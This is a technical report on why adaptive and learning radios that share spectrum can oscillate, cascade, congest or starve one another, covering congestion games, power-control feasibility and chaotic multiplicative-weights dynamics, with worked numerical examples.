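# Instability and congestion among radios that learn to share spectrum

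## How radios share spectrum and what learning changes

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that devices such as phones, Wi-Fi routers, radars and sensors use to send signals through the air. Older radios kept the settings an engineer had fixed, but a growing number now choose their own channel, bandwidth or power as conditions change. Such a radio may work very well alone. When several operate in the same place, each one's choice changes the interference that the others measure, the others respond, and the first then faces new conditions. These adjustments may settle into a good arrangement, but they may also continue indefinitely, spread from neighbour to neighbour, or settle into an arrangement that leaves most of the radios with poor service.

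### Bands, channels and interference

A band is a stretch of spectrum that a regulator opens to certain services under certain rules, and a channel is the slice of it that one transmission occupies. A November 2024 standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, gives a fair idea of how much freedom radios have in 5 GHz wireless local networks, commonly known as Wi-Fi. Channels are normally 20 MHz wide and centred on a grid starting at 5,160 MHz. Devices that can turn their power down may transmit at up to about 200 milliwatts in the lower parts of the band and one watt in the upper part. Within such limits, a device may change frequency when it detects interference.

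Interference is unwanted signal energy that reaches a receiver together with the wanted signal. Engineers express the damage as the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR. For radio 1 it is

SINR₁ = g₁₁P₁ / (N + g₂₁P₂ + g₃₁P₃ + …)

where P₁ is the radio's transmit power, g₁₁ the fraction of that power that arrives at its own receiver, and N the background noise. Every further term is power that arrives from somebody else's transmitter. Suppose the wanted signal arrives with 100 units of power, the noise is 1 and a neighbour contributes 9. The ratio is 10. If the neighbour doubles its power the ratio drops to about 5, and if the neighbour leaves the channel it jumps to 100, although radio 1 has changed nothing in either case. Neel, Reed and Gilles (2002), in *The Role of Game Theory in the Analysis of Software Radio Networks*, used a fuller version in which each interfering term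 also carries a weight for how closely the two waveforms resemble each other. Moving to the next channel may not remove a term entirely, because real filters leak. For that reason Paz, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination*, model interference as something that fades with separation in frequency instead of stopping at the channel's edge.

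A collision occurs when two or more transmissions overlap so badly that at least one fails to get through. The most common defence is listen-before-talk, in which a radio measures the energy on a channel before it sends and waits if the level exceeds a threshold. Wi-Fi adds a random extra wait, because stations waiting for the same busy channel will all find it free at almost the same moment. Listening can still fail when two transmitters are out of range of each other, since both can find the channel clear and their signals can then collide at a receiver between them.

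An existing user of a band, also called an incumbent or primary user, has prior rights, and newer radios must not interfere with it. At 5 GHz the existing users include radars, so the ETSI standard requires wireless networks in much of the band to detect radar signals, stay off a channel for a set period after finding radar on it, and spread themselves almost evenly over the spectrum. The simplest way for a newer radio to share a band is a fixed rule called sense-and-avoid, in which it measures which frequencies are occupied and then transmits on free ones.

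Joseph Mitola III proposed cognitive radio in a Stockholm seminar in 1998 and then in a 1999 article with Gerald Maguire. A cognitive radio observes its surroundings, assesses what the observations mean for its user's needs, plans and picks a response, and acts on it. It also learns from the outcome, which a radio that only adapts does not do.

### The control loop

A learned controller is software that chooses a radio's settings using a policy learned from experience, either during use or in earlier training. In each round, the controller observes something about the channel, chooses a setting, transmits, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome), and updates its policy.

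Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, reduced this to a nearly minimal case. In their simulator, every radio either transmits or stays idle in each time slot. A radio receives a reward of 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a collision and 0 for staying idle. The radios exchange no messages and cannot observe each other's actions or rewards. This is independent learning, in which each controller learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment.

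Bandit learning, the method in that simulation, is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The learner tracks how well each option has worked and favours the better ones, but occasionally tries the others. It keeps no record of the situation it is in.

Q-learning stores a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each situation s. After every step it applies the update Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)], where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The step size α controls how strongly one observation changes the learner's behaviour.

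Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values, or the policy itself, with a neural network, so the controller can handle far more situations than anyone could list. Paz and colleagues use controllers of this type. Each one manages a small wireless network and picks its channel based on users' yes-or-no reports of whether reception is good enough.

These two projects also differ in when the radios learn, which matters a great deal to anyone who must approve a product. Szczech and colleagues' radios start untrained and keep learning for as long as they operate. Paz and colleagues' radios train first, periodically pooling their model parameters, and then run the finished policy without exchanging messages. Both results come from simulation. A frozen policy is in effect a complicated fixed rule, so an engineer can test the same rule that will later go into service. A radio that keeps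 learning may behave differently next month from how it behaved in the laboratory. However, a radio with a frozen policy still adjusts its settings to what it observes, which depends on its neighbours. Such radios can therefore also keep moving around a band in response to one another.

### Why other learners upset the learning

The standard convergence guarantees for a single learner assume a stable environment, in which the same action in the same situation yields the same average reward over time. The slotted simulation shows how a second learner breaks this assumption. With just two radios, if the other one transmits with probability q, my radio's transmission succeeds with probability 1 − q and collides with probability q, so its average reward is 1 − 2q. When the other radio transmits in 30% of slots, the average reward for transmitting is 0.4. Once the other radio has learned to transmit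 in 70% of slots, the average falls to −0.4. My radio's past experience is then a bad guide, even though the channel and hardware have not changed.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change whenever another agent updates, even if the first agent's policy and the underlying environment stay fixed, and that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. Radios face an added difficulty. Sudharman Jayaweera's textbook *Signal Processing for Cognitive Radios* points out that the state of the spectrum results from the combined actions of all the radios, and any one of them may not know what the others did. A radio therefore cannot easily tell whether a neighbour has changed its policy or the weather has changed.

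Radios that learn can still settle without a guarantee that they will. Some of the bandit algorithms in Szczech and colleagues' simulations settled, with good results, but a designer can't assume that this will happen.

Engineers worried about this well before anyone put neural networks in radios. In *Using Game Theory to Analyze Physical Layer Cognitive Radio Algorithms*, Neel, Menon and colleagues complained that most work on cognitive radio had measured the gain to a single link and ignored a major source of interference, other cognitive radios. They argued that when many cognitive radios operate together, each adapts to the others' adaptations, and this recursive process may not settle. Neel (2006), in *Analysis and Design of Cognitive Radio Networks*, warned that algorithms that once looked desirable can lead to catastrophic failures in a network.

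Neel and colleagues expressed this worry as five questions about any adaptive algorithm. Does it have steady states? What are they? Are they desirable? What restrictions on how radios update ensure that they reach one? Are the steady states stable, meaning that a small disturbance does not drive the radios away? They used game theory, a branch of mathematics in which the usual candidate for a steady state is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no radio can gain by changing only its own choice.

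The existence of an equilibrium is the least informative of the five. *Game Models for Cognitive Radio Algorithm Analysis* (Neel, Reed and Gilles, 2004) analyses a network in which every radio adjusts its power to maximise its own SINR at a shared receiver. There is exactly one equilibrium, and in it every radio transmits at full power. Nothing oscillates, but no operator would want this outcome, because the radio nearest the receiver gets by far the best signal, the distant ones get poor signals, and all the batteries drain.

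The same paper gives an example of the opposite problem, a good equilibrium that the radios may never reach. Two radios each have three options. When both choose from the first two, one of them can always gain by switching to the other. The third option gives each radio a higher payoff than it can get from the first two, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose it. But if the radios take turns and each always makes the smallest change that improves its own payoff, they can cycle through the first two options indefinitely. Play converges if a radio at some point takes the largest available improvement instead. Such cycles cannot occur in potential games, where every individual improvement also raises one common function.

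Both examples are mathematical analyses of radios that follow fixed rules. Neel and colleagues explicitly left out the cognitive radio's learning step because a game with fixed payoffs and fixed options is the wrong model for an algorithm that learns. The same questions therefore apply to learned controllers, but answering them requires new work.

### Two radios and two channels

In the smallest case of the problem, two radios can each use either of two channels, and both start on channel 1. They collide. Each follows a sensible rule of switching channels after a collision, so both move to channel 2, collide again, move back, and continue this way forever. Either radio's rule would have worked if the other radio had stayed on its channel.

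Radios can break the loop by deciding at random whether to move. If each radio moves with probability p after a collision, the conflict ends when exactly one of them moves. Either radio can be the one that moves, so the probability per round is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This peaks at p = 1/2, where it equals one half and the expected wait is two rounds. The probability that the two are still colliding after ten rounds is then about one in a thousand. At either p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, the probability of ending the conflict in a given round is 0.18 and the expected wait is about five and a half rounds, so moving too rarely is as bad as moving too often. At p = 1, both radios always move and the original endless loop returns.

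Two radios could end the conflict in a single round if they agreed in advance which one always moves and which one never does. Two copies of the same software have no such agreement, so they need an extra round.

Learning alone does not prevent repeated collisions. Suppose both radios start with a value of 0 for each channel, use a step size of one half, receive a reward of −1 for a collision, and pick the channel with the higher value (channel 1 if the values tie). Both pick channel 1, collide, and lower its value to −0.5. Both then pick channel 2, collide again, and lower its value to −0.5 as well. The tie sends them back to channel 1. Over time, both values sink towards −1 in both radios, even though a radio alone on either channel would succeed every time. An occasional random choice would break the symmetry, and the radios' successes on separate channels would then keep them there.

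One half is the right probability only for this pair. In Szczech and colleagues' simulation, N radios contend for one channel and get the best equal share when each transmits with probability 1/N. A radio that does not know N has to work out this probability from its own successes and collisions.

### Oscillation, cascade, congestion and starvation

The two radios that swap channels forever are an example of oscillation, in which settings or loads keep swinging between states instead of settling. Because the fault is a pattern over time, a single snapshot may not show it.

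In a cascade, one radio's change causes a neighbour to change, which causes a further neighbour to change, and so on. Suppose each flat in a row has its own wireless network. The first network leaves a noisy channel for the one its neighbour is using, the neighbour moves onto the next network's channel, and the disturbance spreads to the other end of the row. A cascade may die out after a few steps, or it may return to where it began and set off another round, becoming an oscillation. Even a short cascade is disruptive because, as Paz and colleagues note, every change of channel interrupts communication.

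Congestion occurs when demand on a channel exceeds what it can carry, so everyone on it gets worse service. It can stay constant over time. For example, if twenty radios each transmit in a random 20% of slots, they average four attempts per slot on a channel with room for one, and only about 6% of slots carry a successful transmission. If each radio cuts back to 5% of slots, that share rises to 38%.

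Starvation occurs when some radios get little or no service while others do well, and an operator who looks only at total throughput can miss it. Szczech and colleagues ran several kinds of bandit on the same task. With a version of Thompson sampling, nearly every slot carried a successful transmission regardless of the number of radios, because one radio had learned to transmit almost always and the others had learned to stay silent. With the Softmax bandit, only about 37% of slots in large networks carried a successful transmission, close to the theoretical limit for fair random access, but the radios shared those slots almost equally.

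Jamming is deliberate, whereas in the four cases above nobody intends harm and each radio works as its designer intended. A jammer transmits to disrupt other radios' reception or to trick them into staying silent. One known attack on early Wi-Fi makes the channel appear busy, so every station in range keeps waiting. Jamming and unintended interference can both produce a busy channel and many lost packets, which makes them harder to tell apart in the field. The distinction matters because an operator can locate a jammer and shut it down, but radios that collide through their own adaptation need different rules.

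## Working out how each radio's choices affect the others

An engineer can predict a lot about a group of adaptive radios before simulating them or switching them on. The first step is to write down five facts about the group.

1. Who interferes with whom, and how strongly in each direction. Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, describe a simple way to measure this. The transmitters take turns sending a pilot signal at a known power while every receiver records what arrives, so M links need M time slots. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Opportunistic Spectrum Access in Cognitive Radio Networks*, use a cruder map, an interference graph that joins two links if they are closer than a set distance. It is quicker to draw but cannot show interference that runs only one way.
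2. What each controller can change, and within what limits. The options may differ between radios, since an existing user nearby can rule out a channel for one radio and not for another.
3. What each controller's reward measures, and in particular whether it counts harm to the neighbours.
4. How often each controller acts, and whether several can act at the same moment.
5. How old each controller's observations are when it acts on them. In *Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks* (2026), for example, learned controllers choose their power knowing only their own links' channel states, and only as they were one time slot earlier.

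The last two entries are best read together. If a radio acts on a measurement that is 50 milliseconds old and its neighbours change settings every 10 milliseconds, each neighbour may have done so five times since the measurement.

### Channel choice as a congestion game

In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, and the payoff from a resource depends on how many players use it. Here the players are radios and the resources are channels. Let g_r(n) be the payoff to each radio on channel r when n radios use it. Ahmad, Tekin and colleagues (2010), in *Spectrum Sharing as Spatial Congestion Games*, apply to this setting a potential function that Rosenthal introduced in 1973:

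φ = Σ_r [g_r(1) + g_r(2) + … + g_r(n_r)]

where n_r is the number of radios on channel r. When one radio moves from channel r to channel s, the sum for r loses its last term, which was the radio's old payoff. The sum for s gains one term, which is the radio's new payoff. So φ changes by exactly the amount that the moving radio gains.

For example, three radios might share two channels. Channel 1 carries 12 Mbit/s and channel 2 carries 9 Mbit/s, and the radios on a channel split its capacity equally.

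| Radios on channel 1 | Radios on channel 2 | Each gets on channel 1 | Each gets on channel 2 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 3 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | – | 22 |

Suppose all three radios start on channel 2. One moves to channel 1 and gains 9, and φ rises by 9. A second follows, because it gets 6 there instead of 4.5, and φ rises by 1.5. The radios are now at an equilibrium, because moving would drop a radio on channel 1 from 6 to 4.5 and the radio on channel 2 from 9 to 4. They had to reach an equilibrium within three improving moves, because φ rises with every such move and has only four possible values here.

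φ is not the total throughput, which is 21 Mbit/s in both of the middle rows. The proof covers any fixed rule under which radios move one at a time and only when they gain. A learned controller that sometimes tries a worse channel to see what happens is outside it.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that the plain congestion game ignores the fact that two transmitters far enough apart can use the same channel without interfering with each other. They therefore count only the users of a channel that interfere with the radio in question. They prove that if all interference is mutual, radios switching to better channels will still always stop eventually when there are only two channels, or when all channels are equally good for any given radio. With three or more unequal channels, the switching may never end.

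Southwell, Huang and Shou (2012), in *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing*, extended both results to interference of varying strength. They also proved a bound useful for planning. If R equally good channels are open to a radio, at any equilibrium it receives at most 1/R of the interference it would receive if every radio used the same channel.

### What breaks the guarantee

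Convergence is easiest to lose when radios move simultaneously. If the three radios start on channel 2 and all update at once, each predicts that it will have the empty channel to itself, so they all move there. They keep switching channels together, like the two radios that kept colliding in the earlier example, and φ alternates between 16.5 and 22 forever.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that two players normally fall into a two-step cycle if each keeps switching to its best response to the other's last move. With random payoffs and enough options, they do so within about 16 steps with 99% probability. In simulations with many options, three or more players following the same rule nearly always reached an equilibrium. Radios can't be counted on to do the same, because random payoffs give the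 players different reasons to move, whereas identical radios in the same place tend to make the same choice at the same time.

A simple remedy is to randomise which radios update. *Adaptive Channel Allocation Spectrum Etiquette for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Nie and Comaniciu, 2006) lets each of N radios reconsider its channel with probability 1/N in each slot, so that on average one does. With 30 radios, exactly one updates in about 37% of slots and two or more in about 26%. In the paper's simulations, simultaneous updates sometimes lowered the potential temporarily, but it then began rising again. *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs for Stable Spectrum Sharing* (2025) uses a ranking instead. Its cells first learn how good each channel is for them, and the cell with the highest estimated rate on any channel then claims that channel before its neighbours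 can.

One-way interference is harder to fix because it can leave the radios with no equilibrium. It arises easily, since even when two transmitters have equal power, one may stand next to the other's receiver, and then only that receiver suffers interference. Southwell and colleagues give an example with three radios and two channels, A and B. Radio 1 disturbs radio 2, radio 2 disturbs radio 3, and radio 3 disturbs radio 1. Radios 1 and 2 start on A, and radio 3 starts on B. Radio 2 moves to B, where it disturbs radio 3. Radio 3 then moves to A and disturbs radio 1, which moves to B and disturbs radio 2. After six moves, all three are back where they started. The radios move one at a time and each move helps the radio that makes it, but with only two channels, at least one radio always shares a channel with the radio that disturbs it. No equilibrium exists on two channels for any one-way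 ring with an odd number of radios, however weak the interference.

Southwell and colleagues simulated 1,000 random networks of six radios and three channels, with a different interference strength in each direction. The radios followed a fixed rule of making one improving move at a time, and 997 of the networks settled. Two of the other three had no equilibrium. The third had one, but the radios had reached a set of arrangements from which no series of improving moves led to it. When interference was mutual, all 1,000 networks settled. At the failure rate of the first simulation, an operator with 10,000 such sites would expect about thirty that never settle. Real sites may do better or worse than random ones, so it is worth drawing the arrows from the first entry of the checklist and looking for closed loops. If there are none, an equilibrium always exists, and the radios can find it by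 choosing in order, starting with those that no other radio disturbs.

Radios may also fail to settle on channels when their rewards differ, for example when one needs a wide channel for video and another needs only a quiet one. Southwell and colleagues recount a 1996 result by Milchtaich that if all radios interfere with each other, an equilibrium always exists, but radios that improve their choices one at a time can cycle without reaching it. If only neighbours interfere, there may be no equilibrium, as in a known example with five radios and three channels. Karelas (2026) notes in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that when two players' rewards are largely unrelated, they often cycle indefinitely even if they take turns choosing their best responses.

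### Selfish and cooperative rewards

Designers can usually choose the reward, so a better one might restore the guarantee. Nie and Comaniciu compared a selfish reward with a cooperative one. The selfish reward is minus the interference that a radio receives on its channel. The cooperative reward also subtracts the interference that the radio causes to others.

The selfish reward has no potential function in general, because the interference radio 1 causes radio 2 need not equal the interference radio 2 causes radio 1. The cooperative reward fixes this by counting the interference on each path against the radios at both ends. Interference between two radios then lowers both their rewards equally, and half the sum of all the rewards is a potential function. In the three-radio ring, the cooperative reward stops the channel switching at once. With radios 1 and 2 on A and radio 3 on B, radio 2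 no longer gains by moving to B, because it would cause as much interference there as it escapes on A. Radio 2 therefore stays on A and continues to receive interference from radio 1.

The simulation had 30 links in a 200-metre square and four channels. Nie and Comaniciu tested the cooperative reward with both a fixed rule (move to the best channel) and a learned controller, and the selfish reward with only the learned controller. The learned controller used no-regret learning, where regret is the reward lost compared with always using the best single channel. It picked each channel with a probability proportional to (1 + β)^U, where U is the total reward the channel would have given so far and β sets how strongly the controller favours channels with higher totals.

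| Method | Controller | Links with average throughput below 0.3 | Channels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Fixed | 51% | Keep changing |
| Selfish reward | Learned | 34% | Keep changing |
| Cooperative reward | Learned | 27% | Settled |
| Cooperative reward | Fixed | 23% | Settled |

Average normalised throughput per link was very similar in the last three rows, so the main benefits of cooperation were fairness and a settled channel plan. The selfish learners' probabilities stopped changing, but one radio ended up choosing channel 1 with probability 0.575 and channel 3 with probability 0.425 in every slot, so it changed channel in about half of all slots. Users would notice these interruptions, even though an engineer who monitored only the learned probabilities would conclude that the radios had converged.

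Cooperation also uses airtime. A radio can measure the interference it receives, but it needs information from its neighbours to estimate the interference it causes. Nie and Comaniciu's radios exchange three messages on a shared control channel for every decision, at twice the power of ordinary data. The simulation assumes that these messages never collide, which makes the result look better than it should. The guarantee also requires every radio to use the cooperative reward, so it does not apply to a band where several manufacturers' products follow different goals.

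### Power control and its feasibility condition

Power differs from channel choice in that a radio can often solve its own problem by making everyone else's worse. The standard fixed rule comes from Foschini and Miljanic (1993), in *A Simple Distributed Autonomous Power Control Algorithm and its Convergence*. Each link has a target for its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio and repeatedly applies

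new power = old power × (target ratio / measured ratio)

Each link multiplies its power by the ratio of its target to its measured value, so a link that measures half its target doubles its power. Each link acts as if the others will keep their powers fixed, although all of them are adjusting. Foschini and Miljanic proved that the powers nevertheless converge exponentially fast whenever some set of powers meets every target. The proof assumes that the path gains stay constant.

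Whether such powers exist depends on a matrix M, whose entry for links i and j is link i's target times the gain from transmitter j to receiver i, divided by link i's direct gain, with zeros on the diagonal. The targets are feasible exactly when the largest eigenvalue of M, the factor by which repeated rounds eventually multiply the powers, is below 1. *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws* (2012) gives a quicker check, whether every row of M adds up to less than 1. Passing this check guarantees feasibility, but feasible targets can also fail it. For example, if two links have targets of 2, direct gains of 1 and cross gains of 2 and 0.1, one row adds up to 4, but the targets are feasible because the largest eigenvalue is 2 × √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

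Now take identical links with direct gain 1, cross gain 0.3, noise 0.1 and target 2. With two links at equal power p, the rule becomes

new p = 2 × (0.1 + 0.3p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

which settles at p = 0.5. There the ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2, as required, and each round removes 40% of the remaining error. Add a third link with the same gains and each receiver has two interferers:

new p = 2 × (0.1 + 0.6p) = 0.2 + 1.2p

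The growth factor is now 1.2. The powers rise from 0.5 to 0.8, 1.16, 1.59 and so on, and if the hardware caps power at 10, they reach the cap in the eleventh round. All three links then transmit at twenty times their original power, but their ratio has risen only from 1.25 to 1.64. More power would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. *Power Optimization in Random Wireless Networks* (2012) describes the same runaway growth in networks whose target lies above the feasible limit. Lowering the target to 1.5 reduces the growth factor to 0.9, and all three links settle at a power of 1.5.

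Old measurements can make even a feasible system unstable. Charalambous, Lestas and Vinnicombe, in *On the Stability of the Foschini-Miljanic Algorithm with Time-Delays*, observe that the rule is provably stable without delays, but in practice delays arise because the receiver has to measure the interference and send the result back. In the two-link example, suppose each link multiplies its current power by a correction based on the ratio one round earlier. If the powers start at 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5, they are 1.23 and 0.22 after five updates, and the swings keep growing because each link is correcting an error it has already corrected. If each link applies only half of each correction, the swings die out. Foschini and Miljanic's general rule includes a step size for this purpose, and they suggested that practical systems might need to reduce it.

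A learned controller rewarded for reaching the same target as the fixed rule is subject to the same feasibility condition, because training cannot find powers that meet the targets if none exist. With three links in the example above, each link can always improve its ratio by raising its own power. If the reward for getting closer to the target outweighs the penalty for using energy, all three will learn to transmit at the cap. Foschini and Miljanic's convergence proof covers only the fixed rule, so whether a learned controller settles needs a separate check, even when the targets are feasible.

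Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos (2025), in *Choose Your Battles*, supply such a proof for one family of learned controllers. Each radio adjusts its power using only a noisy measurement of its own performance. If the targets may be infeasible on the current channels, radios occasionally send a one-bit signal, and those that receive it try other channels. The paper proves that the radios change channel only a finite number of times and eventually meet all their targets, provided some arrangement of channels and powers makes this possible. In the three-link example, a second channel would be enough. Two links would share one channel at a power of 0.5, and the third would need only 0.2 on the other.

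### Equilibria that waste spectrum

A group of radios can pass every test so far and still perform badly. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total payoff at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total that any arrangement could give. A value of 1 means that the radios lose nothing by choosing selfishly, and a value near 0 means that they lose almost all of the achievable total. In the example with 12 and 9 Mbit/s channels, the price of anarchy is 1 because the equilibrium total of 21 Mbit/s is also the highest possible.

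Etkin and colleagues found a case in which the links' equilibrium rate, as a fraction of what they could achieve by cooperating, falls towards 0 as their power grows. Two links share an unlicensed band. Each has direct gain 1, cross gain 1/4, noise 1 and total power P, and can distribute that power over the band however it likes. In the only equilibrium, both spread their power evenly over the whole band. Each then gets log₂(1 + P/(1 + P/4)) bits per second per hertz, which never exceeds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 however large P becomes. If each kept to its own half of the band, it would get ½ log₂(1 + 2P), which grows without limit.

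| Power P | Both spread over the band | Each keeps to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.32 | 5.48 |

At P = 100 the price of anarchy is therefore at most 0.60, and at P = 1,000 at most 0.42. The split does not last among selfish radios because either one can gain by breaking it. At P = 100, a link that puts some of its power into its neighbour's half raises its own rate from 3.83 to 4.14 and cuts the neighbour's to 1.74. The neighbour then has an incentive to do the same.

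Etkin and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that the same radios often interact for a long time. Each link keeps to its half as long as the other does, and if either strays, both spread their power forever after. At P = 100, cheating then gains a link 0.31 once and loses it 1.55 in every later round. This works in theory if the radios value future throughput enough, but permanent punishment is risky in a product because a link that mistakes a burst of noise for cheating would lock both into the bad equilibrium. The threat is also weak when interference is very lopsided, since a link that receives little interference from its neighbour loses little when the neighbour spreads its power. In such cases, Etkin and colleagues calculated losses of up to 50% for one of the links at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. These are mathematical results for radios that know all the channel gains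 and do no learning.

Losses can be much smaller than this. In *Database-assisted Distributed Spectrum Sharing* (2013), access points choose among vacant channels, and in simulation they reached an equilibrium with total throughput within 8% of the best possible. One likely reason is that each access point must pick a single channel, so it cannot spread over the whole band, which was the most wasteful choice in Etkin and colleagues' example. The 8% also describes only the equilibria that one algorithm reached, whereas the price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium.

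The gap between the best and worst equilibria can matter even when convergence is certain. Neel and colleagues simulated ten links, each needing 1 MHz, that used a fixed rule to pick their centre frequencies from a 10 MHz range. A potential function guaranteed that the links would settle, but many equilibria were possible and not all of them spaced the links well. Xu and colleagues addressed this problem by having each radio's reward count its neighbours' throughput as well as its own. They proved that the potential function then equals the throughput of the whole network, so the best channel plan is always an equilibrium. Poorer plans may be equilibria too, and radios that only accept improvements can still stop at one of them.

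## Checking whether the joint learning will settle

A potential function's guarantee does not cover learned controllers that all adjust their probabilities after every round, because many small adjustments in the same direction can add up to a large one. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* that this can keep learners away from equilibrium forever, even in a game that has a potential function and a single equilibrium that is also the best possible arrangement. Their model also gives a formula for how many learners are needed for this to happen.

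### Many radios and two channels

The learners in the model use multiplicative weights. Each one keeps a probability for every option. After each round, it multiplies each probability by (1 − e)^cost, where e is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a radio chooses between two channels with probability 0.5 each, its step size is 0.1, and the channels' costs are 2 and 1. It multiplies the probabilities by 0.81 and 0.9, and after rescaling they are 0.474 and 0.526.

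Chotibut and colleagues studied drivers who choose between two roads. This report applies their model to radio channels, so their proofs cover the mathematics but not how well it describes real radios. Let N radios share two channels, and let x be the share of them on channel 1. The cost of a channel is proportional to the number of radios on it, αNx for channel 1 and βN(1 − x) for channel 2, in units that make α + β = 1. All radios start with the same probabilities, and N is large enough for the share on channel 1 to match the probability of choosing it. At equilibrium the two costs are equal, so x = β. This share, denoted b, also gives the lowest total cost.

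The learning rule turns this round's share into the next one:

next x = x(1 − e)^(αNx) / [x(1 − e)^(αNx) + (1 − x)(1 − e)^(βN(1 − x))]

Now divide the top and bottom by (1 − e)^(αNx). The difference between the two exponents is βN(1 − x) − αNx = N(b − x), so with a = N ln(1/(1 − e)) the formula becomes

next x = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

The number of radios and the step size appear only in the quantity a. Doubling the number of radios therefore has the same effect as roughly doubling a small step size.

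### The stability limit

If the share is exactly b, it stays there. To see what happens after a small disturbance d, take the slope of the formula at x = b, which is 1 − ab(1 − b). The next deviation is then (1 − k)d, where k = ab(1 − b). In other words, for every radio too many on a channel, k radios leave in the next round. If k is below 1, the share approaches b smoothly. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is therefore stable when

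a < 2/(b(1 − b))

For two equal channels, b is 1/2 and the limit is a = 8. With a step size of 0.1, each radio adds ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 to a, so the limit falls between 75 and 76 radios. The table shows the share on channel 1 when 60% of the radios start there.

| Radios | k | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
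| 100 | 2.63 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.88 in turn |

Both rows describe the same software. It would pass a laboratory test with 60 radios but fail at a site with 100.

The slope describes only small disturbances, but Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* that below the limit the share converges to b from any starting point except 0 and 1, where one channel is never tried.

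### Above the limit

For two equal channels, Chotibut and colleagues proved that when a exceeds 8, almost every starting point leads to the same two-step cycle. The swings grow as radios are added. With 100 radios, 88 use one channel at one step, and 88 use the other at the next. With 200, nearly all of them use the same channel at each step.

This fault is easy to miss because the average load is right. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average of x equals b at any value of a, whether or not the radios settle. An hourly report for the 100 radios would show an average of 50 radios on each channel. But most radios are on the crowded channel in any given round, so the average cost per radio is 39.6 per round, instead of 25 at equilibrium. As more radios join, the total cost approaches twice the minimum.

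Operators can detect the problem by recording the variance of the load as well as its average. In this model, the total cost divided by its minimum is 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)), where Var(x) is the variance of the share x. Operators can also detect the problem from regret. A radio that always stayed on one channel, whichever it was, would have an average cost of 25, so each learner's regret is 14.6 per round. But low regret does not prove that the radios have settled. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed a six-player game in which every player's average regret falls to zero while play remains chaotic, although this requires specially matched starting points.

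Learning can behave less regularly when the channels are unequal. Chotibut and colleagues proved that if b is not 1/2, a large enough a always produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. Cycles of every length then exist, and there are infinitely many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. For example, suppose channel 1 should carry three quarters of the radios. With a step size of 0.1, the equilibrium is stable up to 101 radios, and at 228 the system is chaotic. The share on channel 1 then goes from 0.60 to 0.98, 0.17, 1.00, 1.00, 0.58 and 0.99.

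An operator may see regular behavior even where chaos has been proved. Bielawski and colleagues point out that if b is a fraction with denominator n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a regular cycle of n rounds. Erratic paths still exist, but a network would almost never start on one. In other cases the outcome depends on the starting point. In their numerical experiments with a = 26 and b = 0.3868, which corresponds to about 247 radios, a cycle of four rounds and another of six were both stable. An engineer who tested this group from a single starting point would see only one of them.

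Chotibut and colleagues proved that with three or more channels, chaos still appears at high enough demand, even if all the channels are equal. However, the slope calculation shows that the limit on the number of radios rises in proportion to the number of channels. If the cost of a channel is the number of radios on it, a step size of 0.1 is stable up to an average of about 19 radios per channel, however many equal channels there are.

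Other learning rules have the same weakness. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the result to a wider family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and Piliouras and colleagues found chaos with ordinary gradient descent.

### The two-radio case

The first proof of this kind, by Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, covered only two learners choosing between two equal options. Each player's loss is half the number of players on its option. Both players use a step size of about 0.99995 and start with the same probabilities. From almost every such start, they end up in a two-step cycle in which both choose option 1 with probability 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. Two radios in this cycle would pick the same channel about 75% of the time, which is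 worse than the 50% from tossing coins. The paper also proved that the players' behaviour can be chaotic when the options are unequal and the step size is even larger.

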